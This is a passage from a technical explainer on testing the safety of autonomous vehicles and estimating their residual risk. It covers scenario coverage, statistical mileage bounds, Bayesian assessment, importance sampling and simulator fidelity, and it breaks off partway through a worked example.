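Both methods exposed all three faults. Random choice triggered each fault more often, but with 100 runs the differences could be due to chance. The faults caused crashes in many situations, so almost any reasonable set of tests would have found them. A fault that appeared only in one unusual combination would have been a better test of whether coverage helps.

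Situation coverage did show more clearly where the car was weak. Random selection tested some pairs of routes so rarely that their measured failure rates were 100 per cent. More even testing showed that crashes became more common as water accumulated on the road, probably because the water caused errors in the camera network, while low friction made little difference. But 100 runs over 12 pairs of routes is only about eight runs per pair. If four of eight runs end in a crash, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true crash rate is 16 to 84 per cent.

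### Sifakis's objection

Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2007, thinks that the field lacks something more basic. In an October 2026 interview with the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Xiao (2026), *对话图灵奖得主希发基思* ("A conversation with Turing Award winner Sifakis"), Sifakis dismissed companies' claims of ten billion or more simulated miles without an accident. Such numbers mean little, Sifakis argued, unless the company relates them to real driving and discloses the weather, roads and vehicle configuration. Engineers also need a coverage criterion, a way to show that the tests include every possible kind of dangerous situation. Conventional software has one and autonomous vehicles do not. Without it, Sifakis said, there is no scientific basis for asserting that a robotaxi is safe. (Since June 2026, Sifakis has advised Caocao Mobility, a ride-hailing company that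 plans a fleet of 100,000 robotaxis.)

*In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study of developers at several companies, found that participants had no established method for deciding when scenario coverage was sufficient.

Sifakis's conclusion is probably too strong, though. A pollster can estimate an election result from a random sample without visiting every town. Similarly, tests drawn from the operational profile can support an estimate of the pfs, the chance of failure per scenario, even if there is no coverage criterion and the tests don't cover every kind of danger. The tester does need to know the profile and run enough tests to see rare failures.

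Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, explain why ordinary coverage arguments fail for driving software. A tester who runs a limited number of scenarios has to infer something about the rest, and they identify two properties that this inference needs:

- *Rationality*: if the car passes a difficult test, it also passes easier versions of it.
- *Determinacy*: if the car completes a manoeuvre safely, it also does so when the test starts from any point along the way.

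A simplex monitor can be designed so that if its stopping-distance rule accepts a command with a 45-metre gap, it also accepts the same command with any larger gap. Learned controllers don't come with a comparable guarantee.

### Testing at the edge of the possible

Li and colleagues propose first calculating the hardest test that a car can still pass. Suppose a car is 12 metres from the point where it merges onto a main road, travelling at 4 m/s. If it accelerates at 2 m/s², it reaches the merge point in 2 seconds at 8 m/s. A car on the main road at 15 m/s covers 30 metres in that time, so it must start at least 30 metres from the merge point. If a vehicle is standing on the road beyond, the merging car also needs room to stop. Braking from 8 m/s at 4 m/s² takes 8 metres.

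The hardest feasible test therefore has the approaching car at 30 metres and the standing vehicle at 8. With less room, the merging car has to wait, and a test that required it to go would be unfair. If the approaching car starts more than 45 metres away, the merging car can get there first without changing speed, so passing that test proves little. The useful tests lie in between. A rational car that passes at 30 and 8 metres will also pass at 35 and 12, so a few tests near the limit can replace many others.

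Counting crashes can mislead as badly as counting miles, partly because unfair tests are common. Li and colleagues cite an earlier test method that placed vehicles at random and had them drive at constant speed. It produced 1,109 crashes, and the other vehicles were responsible for all of them. Another method produced 52 crashes, but they came from only four distinct situations.

The researchers tried their method on eight openly available driving systems in simulation. Four were modular, with separate software for perception and planning, and four were end-to-end neural networks. The tests involved merging, changing lanes, and crossing intersections with yield signs or traffic lights. Every system failed some tests near the limit, where the car has to choose between waiting and going. The highest failure rate was 71.5 per cent, for a system called Transfuser at intersections with yield signs.

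Five of the eight also violated rationality by failing a test after passing a harder one. These were all four end-to-end networks and one modular system, Apollo. Where these failures occurred, they made up 1.7 to 7.3 per cent of the tests. In a related check, LMDrive merged safely ahead of a car 35 metres away. When the researchers added a second car behind the first, at 45 metres, LMDrive waited for both. Waiting was safe, but the second car did not affect whether LMDrive could merge, which shows that an irrelevant detail can change a test's outcome.

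Determinacy failed even more widely, with all eight systems violating it when accelerating and seven when braking. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop when a test started at 27.5 m/s than it did after slowing to that speed in a test where it braked safely from 30 m/s. For Autoware, another modular system, the difference was 22 metres.

A delay before full braking may explain some of this. At 27.5 m/s, a car covers 22 to 26 metres in 0.8 to 0.95 seconds, so a delay of that length would account for the whole difference. A car that is already braking has no such delay. If so, the cars are behaving consistently, but speed and position do not fully describe their state. This is still a problem for coverage, because the tester has to add brake pressure, and perhaps the software's memory of recent events, to the list of parameters.

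For systems that are both rational and determinate, Li and colleagues can calculate a meaningful coverage ratio. They divide the range of starting speeds into intervals, test the hardest cases at the ends of each interval, and calculate the share of feasible situations those tests account for. Using more intervals brings the ratio closer to 100 per cent. None of the eight systems had both properties, so the ratio does not apply to any of them. Li and colleagues recommend designing driving software to have both from the start, but find it hard to imagine how anyone could guarantee rationality in an end-to-end network. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) also doubts that current AI can reliably provide it.

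Even for an ideal system, the method covers only a small part of driving. Each test has a single conflict with one approaching vehicle, which always obeys the traffic rules, and the tested car's equipment works perfectly. The tests leave out pedestrians who step into the road, drivers who run red lights, and conflicts with several road users at once.

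## How much risk can remain after the coverage target is met?

A coverage score of 100 per cent is compatible with almost any level of risk. The pfs, the chance of failure in a randomly drawn scenario, shows why once it is split up by logical scenario. If the ODD consists of n logical scenarios that do not overlap, then

pfs = θ₁Op₁ + θ₂Op₂ + … + θₙOpₙ.

Here Opᵢ is the share of real driving that belongs to logical scenario i, and θᵢ is the chance that the vehicle fails in a concrete scenario drawn at random from that share. Zhao and colleagues obtain this sum from their integral for the pfs.

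Suppose an ODD had only three logical scenarios:

| Logical scenario | Share of driving | Chance of failure | Contribution to pfs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following other traffic | 90% | 1 in 10 million | 0.09 in a million |
| Another car cuts in | 9.9% | 1 in a million | 0.10 in a million |
| Stopped car in the lane | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1.00 in a million |

The pfs is about 1.2 in a million, and the rarest scenario accounts for most of it. One test per row is enough for 100 per cent coverage. If the vehicle actually failed at one in ten stopped cars, the pfs would be about 100 in a million, but the vehicle would probably still pass a single test with a stopped car. The coverage score doesn't measure how common each scenario is or how likely the vehicle is to fail in it.

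### A bound from the uncovered share

Suppose the covered scenarios make up 99 per cent of driving, and the tester has somehow established that the vehicle fails in at most one in a million of them. The tester knows nothing about the other 1 per cent, and so has to allow for a failure every time:

pfs ≤ 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 10⁻².

The guaranteed upper bound is one failure in 100 scenarios. The covered part contributes only one failure per million scenarios to that bound, so even perfect driving there would barely lower it. Lowering the bound to two in a million would require shrinking the uncovered share to one scenario in a million.

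The vehicle will almost certainly do better than the bound, because few cars fail in every unfamiliar situation. If it fails in one in 1,000 of the uncovered scenarios, those scenarios add 10⁻⁵ to the pfs, still ten times the contribution of the covered ones. But the coverage score is no evidence that the failure rate in uncovered scenarios is one in 1,000 rather than one in ten.

The 99 per cent also has to be a share of *driving*, not of the boxes in a parameter grid.

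### What one pass is worth

The bound assumes that the vehicle rarely fails in covered scenarios, but one passed test per box is far from enough to show this. A vehicle that fails in half of a box's scenarios has a 50% chance of passing a single random test there.

*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* gives a formula for the number of independent tests that a box needs. To estimate its failure rate to within ε, with confidence 1 − δ, the tester runs at least

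ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

tests. For an accuracy of one percentage point at 95 per cent confidence, that is 18,445 tests. The paper states the guarantee for all boxes at once, but the formula only supports it for one box at a time. Covering all 20 boxes of the stopped-car example together would take about 33,400 tests in each.

Researchers can reduce these numbers by treating a pass in one case as evidence about similar cases. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) does this for scenarios such as cut-ins. It fits the starting conditions to data on human driving and sorts the cases into five risk levels, from trivial to infeasible. It assumes that a hidden failure is less likely in a case if the case is easier or the vehicle has passed more neighbouring cases. If the vehicle passes every sampled case, the method certifies that the vehicle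 avoids collisions in a stated proportion of all cases.

This method comes closer than ordinary coverage to supplying the missing θᵢ, but it sets the risk at each level to a chosen constant and assumes that the vehicle behaves similarly in similar cases. Five of the eight driving systems that Li, Sifakis and colleagues tested failed a test after passing a harder one. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that behaviour is not always smooth between test points, and that a survey of the field found no method for ensuring that it is.

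### Failure-free tests drawn at random

A tester who draws scenarios at random from the operational profile does not need to assume anything about neighbouring cases. If the true pfs is θ, the vehicle passes n independent random tests with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for θ gives approximately

θ = 3/n.

By the rule of three, a tester who runs 10,000 random tests without a failure can say with 95 per cent confidence that the pfs is below 3 in 10,000. A vehicle with a higher pfs would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. If the 20 tests that fully covered the stopped-car grid had been drawn at random, the tester could say with the same confidence only that the vehicle fails in less than 14 per cent of approaches.

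ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without any component breaking, contains the same calculation for road tests. The required distance without an event is −ln(α)/A, where A is the highest acceptable rate of the event per kilometre and α is the acceptable chance of passing a vehicle that exceeds that rate. This comes to 3/A at 95 per cent confidence and 4.6/A at 99 per cent. Betschinske and colleagues write that the standard's own example uses 67 per cent confidence and that moving to 99 per cent multiplies the distance by 4.6. That factor fits a starting confidence of 63 per cent, at which the required distance is 1/A.

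If an event occurs before the end of the distance, the vehicle fails the test. The tester cannot keep driving until the average looks good again, because this gives a bad vehicle extra chances to pass by luck. A test that allows for one event from the outset needs a distance of about 4.7/A at 95 per cent confidence.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND Corporation study *Driving to Safety*, applied this arithmetic to deaths on American roads. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, restate the result. Human drivers in 2013 had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an autonomous vehicle is no worse, it must drive

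3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years. Showing that the vehicle is 20 per cent better than human drivers takes about 5 billion miles in the RAND analysis, because the test then has to allow for some deaths along the way.

The rule of three also gives the amount of testing needed for the uncovered 1 per cent. To show that the pfs is at most two in a million, the tester would have to establish that the vehicle fails in at most one in 10,000 uncovered scenarios. That takes 30,000 uncovered scenarios without a failure, and a car in ordinary traffic meets that many in about 3 million encounters. But 3 million random encounters without a failure would be enough to show that the whole pfs is below one in a million, without any coverage metric. Coverage saves effort here only if testers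 can produce the uncovered scenarios faster than they occur in traffic, which requires knowing what those scenarios are.

### Does it help to target the dangerous scenarios?

Developers also test to find and fix faults. Concentrating on difficult scenarios seems better for this than waiting for random ones, and Zhao and colleagues use a simple model to work out when it is.

The vehicle has a single fault that makes it fail in a proportion q of real scenarios. If any of t tests reveals the fault, the developer removes it and the pfs falls to zero. Otherwise the pfs stays at q. A random test reveals the fault with probability q, so the expected pfs after random testing is

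q(1 − q)ᵗ.

If each targeted test reveals the fault with probability d, the expected pfs is

q(1 − d)ᵗ.

Targeted testing is therefore better only if d is greater than q. Take a fault that affects one scenario in 10,000, and a budget of 10,000 tests:

| Kind of test | Chance that one test reveals the fault | Chance that the fault survives | Expected pfs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10⁻⁴ | 37% | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
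| Targeted, well aimed | 10⁻³ | 0.005% | 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Targeted, badly aimed | 10⁻⁵ | 90% | 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

Well-aimed tests leave about 8,000 times less risk than random ones, and badly aimed tests leave about two and a half times more.

Dividing tests evenly among scenarios helps to find faults in rare scenarios but can miss rare faults in common ones. Suppose the tester divides the 10,000 tests equally among 100 logical scenarios, and the fault occurs in only one of them. If that scenario makes up 0.1 per cent of driving, the vehicle must fail in a tenth of the scenario's cases to reach q = 10⁻⁴, and 100 tests will almost certainly reveal the fault. If the scenario is ordinary car-following, at 20 per cent of driving, the vehicle reaches the same q by failing in only one in 2,000 cases. The 100 tests then miss the fault 95 per cent of the time, whereas random testing would have put about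 2,000 tests in that scenario.

The argument predates self-driving cars. Hamlet and Taylor questioned the value of dividing up a program's inputs in this way in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (1990). Frankl, Hamlet, Littlewood and Strigini built the model that Zhao and colleagues adapted in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (1998), and their version allows for several faults. Both papers concern ordinary software, where the number of faults found is also a poor guide to how much safer the program has become. A study of large IBM systems found that more than 60 per cent of faults were "5,000-year bugs". Each would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of use, so a developer could fix hundreds of them and barely change the failure rate.

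The model assumes that a repair removes the fault and adds no others, which is optimistic for a learned controller because developers repair it by retraining. The model also compares the results expected before testing. After a targeted campaign with no failures, the tester cannot apply the rule of three, because the tests did not come from the operational profile. The tester can estimate the pfs from these tests only if they know how much more often each scenario was tested than it occurs in traffic, and correct for the difference.

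### Situations that nobody has recorded

The sum over logical scenarios also requires a complete list of them. A list cannot be checked against situations nobody has seen, but the recorded data can suggest how many are missing. If many types of situation appear only once in the data, there are probably many more that do not appear at all.

I. J. Good and Alan Turing turned this into an estimate while working on the Enigma cipher during the Second World War, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022). In a random sample of n observations, let f₁ be the number of types that occur exactly once. The chance that the next observation will be of a type not yet seen is then approximately

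f₁/n.

For example, suppose a developer records 2,000 random encounters and sorts them into 140 types, of which 30 occur once. The estimate is 30/2,000, so about 1.5 per cent of encounters belong to types missing from the list. This is because any of the 2,000 encounters could equally well have come last, and in 30 of those cases the last encounter would have been of a new type.

*Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) restricts the count to items that interest the searcher, which would suit a safety assessor. If six of the 30 types were dangerous, about 0.3 per cent of encounters would be of dangerous types that the developer has never recorded. The estimate does not identify these types or show how the vehicle would handle them. Without other evidence, the bound on the pfs includes the full 1.5 per cent.

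The estimate can also be inaccurate. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that any method of estimating the unseen share has a typical error of at least 0.5/√n in some cases, where n is the number of encounters. For 2,000 encounters, that is 1.1 percentage points, nearly as large as the estimate itself.

The result also depends on how narrowly types are defined. "A cyclist crosses from the left" may occur 40 times in the data, but "a cyclist crosses from the left in heavy rain at dusk" only once. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) measured this effect in data from body-worn motion sensors by estimating the share of use that falls into types with fewer than a chosen number of examples. That share rose when they added the tilt of the sensor and then the intensity of movement to the definition of a type, which increased the number of types from 14 to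 44 and then 78. With a still finer definition, about 95 per cent of use fell into types with fewer than five examples. The real share could be even higher, because they calculated it from recorded frequencies, which count types missing from the data as zero.

A different approach is to set a stopping rule for collecting data. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *How certain are we that our automated driving system is safe?*, cite Hauer and colleagues (2019), who treated the search for scenario types as the coupon collector's problem. The problem is to work out how many packets someone has to buy to get every card in a set, when each packet contains one random card. If there were 50 scenario types, all equally common, a car would need 225 encounters on average to meet them all, and 342 to have at least a 95 per cent chance of doing so.

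Some scenario types are much rarer than others. If a type makes up one encounter in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 encounters to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. The developer therefore has to choose the lowest frequency that matters and accept that rarer types may be missing from the data. Together, these rarer types can still matter. For example, ten thousand types that each occur once in a million encounters make up 1 per cent of all encounters, and about 97 per cent of those types will still be missing after 30,000 encounters. Collecting more data will not help if the recording cars never go where a situation occurs, a problem that Betschinske and colleagues also raise.

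### When the target is too strict for testing

Some systems require a failure rate so low that no feasible amount of testing could demonstrate it, as Littlewood and Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Autonomous vehicles can easily reach this limit. To show that its cars were 100 times safer than human drivers, a company would have to drive 27.5 billion miles instead of the 275 million, which would take the fleet of 100 cars over 1,200 years.

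The tester needs another source of confidence, such as a verified safety mechanism or experience with similar vehicles. Bayesian statistics can combine that evidence with test results. An assessor states how likely each possible failure rate seemed before the tests, then uses the results to update those probabilities. But nobody can justify a complete set of probabilities for failure rates of one in a billion, and when the tests produce few or no failures, the final estimate depends heavily on the initial probabilities.

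Zhao, Salako and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this problem. The assessor makes only a limited statement, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that the vehicle meets its engineering goal". Many sets of probabilities are consistent with that statement, and the method finds the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

Let ε be the engineering goal, c the prior confidence that the vehicle meets it, and p the less demanding rate that the assessor wants to demonstrate. After n miles without a failure, the worst case puts the good vehicle exactly at ε and the bad one only just above p, where it is hardest to expose. The confidence that the failure rate is no higher than p is then at least

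c(1 − ε)ⁿ / [c(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − p)ⁿ].

In the main example, the goal is to be 100 times safer than human drivers, and the assessor wants 95 per cent confidence that the vehicle is at least as safe as they are. An assessor who starts with 90 per cent confidence in the goal has odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1, an improvement by a factor of 2.1, which takes 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who starts with 10 per cent confidence needs an improvement by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles. The RAND figure of 275 million miles lies between the two.

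This saving depends on the assessor being 90 per cent sure, before any road test, that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest that a simple, verified safety channel beside the learned software could justify such confidence, though how much confidence a given monitor justifies is a separate question. However far the car drives, the method cannot support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, because the assessor's initial statement did not cover lower rates.

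Betschinske and colleagues do not accept this use of prior confidence, because no standard method exists for turning expert knowledge into probabilities. Until one does, they recommend treating all failure rates as equally likely at the start. For a test without failures, this gives almost exactly the RAND result. Zhao, Salako and colleagues would reply that "equally likely" is also an assumption, and that no evidence supports it. The conservative method at least makes explicit what the assessor has to believe.

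The conservative method requires much more driving after a failure. Suppose the car has been involved in one death, and the company wants to show a rate below 4.12 deaths per billion miles. It needs 1.15 billion miles in total if it treats all rates as equally likely, but 3.88 billion under the conservative method with 90 per cent initial confidence. A death would have been very unlikely if the car were as safe as the assessor had believed, so it counts heavily against that belief.

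### When conditions or failures change

All these figures assume that the vehicle and its surroundings stay the same. Zhao, Salako and colleagues also consider a company that has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city and wants to operate in another. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, no further miles are needed. If the assessor is 99 per cent confident of this, the company has to drive about 19 million miles in the new city, and at 80 per cent about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the first city required because the assessment there started from strong confidence in the car, while the case for the second city depends on a comparison that the assessor doubts.

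Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply similar reasoning to a car that has driven through the winter and now faces summer conditions. They assume that difficult scenarios fall from 14 to 9 per cent of driving, and that the assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no worse. In their example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure provide about as much evidence as 120 summer ones. Additional winter driving brings less and less benefit.

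*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) extends the method to a runtime monitor's missed dangers and false alarms. Its assessor is initially 90 per cent confident that the two error rates together are below a tiny target. The monitor then makes one error after a long run of correct decisions.

If the records do not show which kind of error the monitor made, the analysis implies that further correct decisions can restore the lost confidence. If they do show it, confidence drops to zero and no number of correct decisions will restore it, because the assessor's initial statement allowed for a good monitor that never makes that kind of error, and one such error rules that monitor out. Confidence can recover if the assessor has evidence that even the best monitors occasionally make each kind of error, but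 this may take about a thousand times as many correct decisions as the analysis that ignores the type of error implies. An assessor who ignores the type of error to be cautious may therefore reach a far too optimistic conclusion.

They also examine the assumption that successive decisions are independent. A monitor that makes a million correct decisions in a row on an empty motorway may have faced only easy cases. When the assessor has some doubt about independence, confidence in the monitor first rises as correct decisions accumulate but eventually falls towards zero, because a very long run without errors becomes better evidence of easy conditions than of a good monitor.

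### Estimating exposure and crash probability

The most complete scenario-based estimates cover both factors of the sum, estimating exposure from recorded traffic and crash probability from simulation. De Gelder and Op den Camp, at TNO, worked through an example using 63 hours of data from twenty drivers, who each drove a 50-kilometre route six times on city streets, country roads and motorways. They tested a simple adaptive cruise control that could brake at up to 6 m/s², with no human intervening.

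| Scenario | Encounters per hour | Crash probability per encounter | Crashes per hour | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead slows down | 20.6 | 0.73% | 0.151 | 0.033 |
| Another car cuts in | 4.7 | 0.19% | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| Approaching a slower car | 4.6 | 0.92% | 0.043 | 0.024 |

Together these come to about one crash every five hours. No manufacturer would sell such a system as a self-driving car, but the study used it because it was simple and crashed often enough to measure. The method also shows where the uncertainty comes from. When a car ahead slows down, the limited driving data contributed 11 times as much uncertainty to the crash probability as the limited number of simulations, so running more simulations would have helped very little.

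A single encounter visibly raised the estimated risk of approaching a slower car. After about 37 hours, one of the drivers, doing 100 km/h, came up behind a vehicle travelling at 41 km/h. The estimate rose because most simulated crashes occurred at such extreme values. A better system would crash only in even more extreme situations, and 63 hours of driving might not contain any. The estimate would then depend on the shape of the curve the researchers had fitted to the data. They expect a modern system to need much more data.

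The calculation also leaves out every scenario type that is not in the table. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, propose extending it to the entire ODD and multiplying each crash probability by the severity of the injuries. This requires finding all the scenarios and keeping their frequencies up to date. According to *CUBICS* (2026), existing methods still handle changing operational profiles and unknown scenarios poorly.

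Breaking a risk into factors can greatly reduce road testing when one factor is easy to measure. Suppose an emergency braking system is allowed to cause at most one rear-end collision in 10 million kilometres by braking needlessly. Demonstrating this directly takes 30 million kilometres without such a collision. If only one needless braking in 100 leads to a collision, the system can be allowed one needless braking in 100,000 kilometres, and 300,000 kilometres without one are enough. But the tester now also needs evidence for the "one in 100", and the uncertainties add up, so two estimates at 97.5 per cent confidence each give 95 per cent for the combination. Betschinske and colleagues warn that such a factor may also differ between systems, so a value measured on an earlier car may be wrong for the new one.

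One study compared ten ways of reducing road tests, including Bayesian statistics and scenario-based testing, and found that none could fully replace driving on public roads. It found no published figure for how much coverage is enough in scenario-based testing.

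## How well does simulation predict rare failures on the road?

The cruise control that de Gelder and Op den Camp tested crashed often enough in simulation for them to measure its crash probability directly. But a good autonomous vehicle crashes so rarely that a tester may run a million simulations without seeing a crash. Developers therefore simulate dangerous situations more often than they occur in traffic, and correct for this when they calculate the crash rate. This gives the crash rate in the simulator, but the vehicle may fail more often, or in other ways, on the road.

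### Importance sampling

To estimate a crash rate to within 30 per cent, with 90 per cent confidence, a tester needs to see about 30 crashes. If the vehicle crashes in one simulated run in five million, that takes 150 million runs. Crashes are also rare in recorded traffic. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) puts the chance of a crash at any one time step between one in a billion and one in a million, so even huge datasets give noisy estimates.

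Importance sampling can reach the same precision with far fewer runs. The tester makes dangerous runs more common in the simulator, then gives each crash a weight to reflect how much rarer it would be in real traffic:

crash rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Here n is the number of runs, and xᵢ is one run, including everything other road users do. I(xᵢ) is 1 if the vehicle crashes and 0 otherwise. P(xᵢ) is the probability of that run in real traffic, and q(xᵢ) is its probability in the altered simulator.

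For example, suppose the car ahead brakes hard in one encounter in 10,000. The vehicle crashes in a tenth of those encounters and in no others, so its true crash rate is one in 100,000. The tester simulates 1,000 encounters and makes the car ahead brake hard in half of them:

| Encounter | Share of real traffic | Share of simulated runs | Weight | Crashes | Crashes × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
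| Car ahead brakes hard | 0.01% | 50% | 0.0002 | 50 | 0.01 |
| Everything else | 99.99% | 50% | about 2 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing 0.01 by 1,000 runs gives one in 100,000, the correct rate. The standard error is about 14 per cent of the estimate. Without importance sampling, the tester would need about five million runs for the same precision.

The weights require a model of how often each situation occurs in real traffic. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a traffic simulator built to reproduce those frequencies. The altered simulator must also be able to produce every kind of run that could end in a crash. If both conditions hold, the estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be correct on average over many repeated campaigns, although a single campaign can still be badly wrong.

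### Searching for crashes gives no rate

Adaptive stress testing also makes simulated traffic more dangerous, but its purpose is to find plausible sequences of events that end in a crash. A learning algorithm controls the vehicle's surroundings and is rewarded for causing a crash, with a higher reward if the events are plausible. The tester gets a set of crashes to study and an idea of how likely each sequence is. The total probability of a crash remains unknown, because the search may miss other sequences that lead to one.

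*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a search of this kind on a simulated three-lane highway. The search algorithm controlled the eight cars nearest to the vehicle under test. In one of the crashes it found, three of those cars boxed the vehicle in. A developer can learn from such a crash even if it would almost never happen, but anyone estimating the residual risk needs to know how often it would happen.

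### A thousand times fewer tests

The main part of the same study, published in *Nature*, combined learned traffic behaviour with importance sampling. The surrounding cars drive normally most of the time, but at critical moments a neural network sets the probability that the most threatening car makes a dangerous manoeuvre, and the simulator records the importance weight.

Training this network was difficult because ordinary driving is almost never dangerous, so few moments in the data were useful. Feng and colleagues removed the non-critical moments from the training data and connected the critical ones. On a two-lane highway, this removed 99.8 per cent of the time steps.

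The vehicle crashed in 3.2 of every 1,000 runs in the altered traffic, compared with 1.6 of every 10 million in normal simulated traffic. After weighting, the two rates agreed within the precision of the test. The new method needed an average of 91,000 runs, while ordinary simulation needed 190 million, a speed-up of about 2,100 times.

The researchers also drove a real car, running the open-source driving software Autoware, among virtual traffic on two test tracks. They reached their target precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, and calculated that ordinary testing would have taken more than 20 million on each. However, they varied only the road layout and the behaviour of other vehicles, not conditions such as weather. Their comparison shows only that the fast method agrees with the slow one in the same simulator.

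The strongest successor, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (October 2026), comes from the same group at the University of Michigan. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested a newer version of Autoware over about 3,500 laps of a simulated town with traffic lights and roundabouts. They estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. Autoware also got stuck in a small roundabout if another car entered at a particular relative position, a previously unknown bug that its developers then fixed.

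Importance sampling is not really necessary for a vehicle that crashes every 330 miles, because ordinary simulation would produce 30 crashes in about 10,000 miles. For a vehicle as safe as a human driver, the same number of crashes would take about 10 million miles. The study shows that the method can find faults and measure a poor driver's crash rate in complex traffic, but it did not test the method on a vehicle good enough to deploy.

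### When the search misses a type of failure

Suppose the vehicle in the hard-braking example also fails to recognise an unusual trailer, and crashes, in one ordinary encounter in 10,000. Its true crash rate is now 11 in 100,000. The tester still runs only 500 ordinary encounters, so there is a 95 per cent chance that none of them reveals this fault. If none does, the estimate stays at about one in 100,000, with the same standard error of 14 per cent. The estimate is then about one-eleventh of the true rate, and the tester cannot tell from the results that it is too low.

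The estimator is still unbiased. In the other 5 per cent of campaigns, the trailer usually causes a single crash with a weight of 2, which raises the estimate to about 18 times the true rate. These overestimates balance the many underestimates on average, but a tester who runs only one campaign will probably get an underestimate.

*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves that importance sampling can greatly underestimate the failure probability of even a very simple system, while the standard error stays small. In the system, a single quantity follows a bell curve, and values that are too high or too low cause failure. The tester knows only about the high failures and samples around them. If the system fails above 4 standard deviations or below −3, the true failure probability is about 1 in 700, but the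 estimate settles near 1 in 32,000. With 10,000 samples, the calculated standard error is only about 2 per cent of the estimate. More samples would not help, because each has only about a one in a trillion chance of landing among the low failures.

One standard method repeatedly shifts its sampling towards the failures it has already found. On a test problem with two variables and two separate regions of failure, a basic version of this method found only one region and gave estimates about 50 per cent too low, though their apparent error was often below 5 per cent. A version that allowed for two regions did well, but a tester of real driving software does not know how many regions to allow for.

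The Michigan method has a weakness of this kind. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* explains that the method chooses which car to make dangerous by multiplying the probability of each manoeuvre by the chance that it would cause a crash. It estimates that chance using a model of a human driver in place of the vehicle under test. If the vehicle fails where a human would cope easily, nothing in the method makes the simulator produce that situation more often. Such failures may be common. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90 per cent of autonomous-vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand.

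### An upper bound instead of an estimate

Arief and colleagues developed a method that counts unexplored cases as failures, so that a missed region cannot make the result look better. It works as follows:

1. The tester runs a first batch of simulations, using any search method, and records which ones the vehicle passed.
2. The method assumes that a vehicle that passes a test also passes every test that is easier in all respects. If it copes when the car 20 metres ahead brakes at 6 m/s², for example, it also copes at 25 metres and 5 m/s².
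3. Cases that are no harder than a passed test count as safe. All other cases count as failures, whether or not anyone has tested them.
4. A neural network learns a smoother version of this boundary. The researchers then adjust it until it marks nothing as safe that step 3 would count as a failure.
5. Importance sampling estimates how often the cases on the failure side of the boundary occur.

The result is an upper bound on the crash rate in the simulator, apart from a small sampling error. If the neural network is poor, the bound is loose but still valid. In the two-variable problem, the bounds always contained the true value, even when it was as small as four in a trillion trillion.

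The method depends on the assumption in step 2, that a vehicle that passes a hard case will also pass easier ones. Li, Sifakis and colleagues found that most of the driving systems they tested lacked this rationality. For such systems, the method could mark a dangerous case as safe because the vehicle had passed a harder one. The assumption also requires variables that run from easy to hard, such as speed and distance, so it can't be applied to the appearance of a trailer.

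### Three sources of error

Even a perfect estimate of the crash rate in the simulator may be wrong for the road. Zhao and colleagues separate the possible errors. Let θₛ be the true pfs (the chance of failure per scenario) in the simulator and θᵣ the true pfs on the road. The tester has only an estimate of each, eₛ and eᵣ. The difference between the estimates is

eₛ − eᵣ = (eₛ − θₛ) + (θₛ − θᵣ) + (θᵣ − eᵣ).

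The term eₛ − θₛ is sampling error in the simulator, which shrinks with more simulated runs or better importance sampling. The term θᵣ − eᵣ is sampling error on the road, which shrinks with more driving. The middle term, θₛ − θᵣ, is the simulator's bias, which shrinks only with a more faithful simulator, not with more tests.

Zhao and colleagues propose a test called Risk Estimation Fidelity. A simulator passes if its estimate lies within ε of the road estimate with confidence above 1 − α. The assessor chooses ε and α in advance. In their worked example, ε is 0.02, the required confidence is 0.95, and the "failures" are near misses, which are common enough to count.

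The vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, a rate of 3.4 per cent. In 2,000 comparable simulated scenarios it has 45, or 2.25 per cent. The estimates differ by 0.0115. The standard error of that difference combines both samples:

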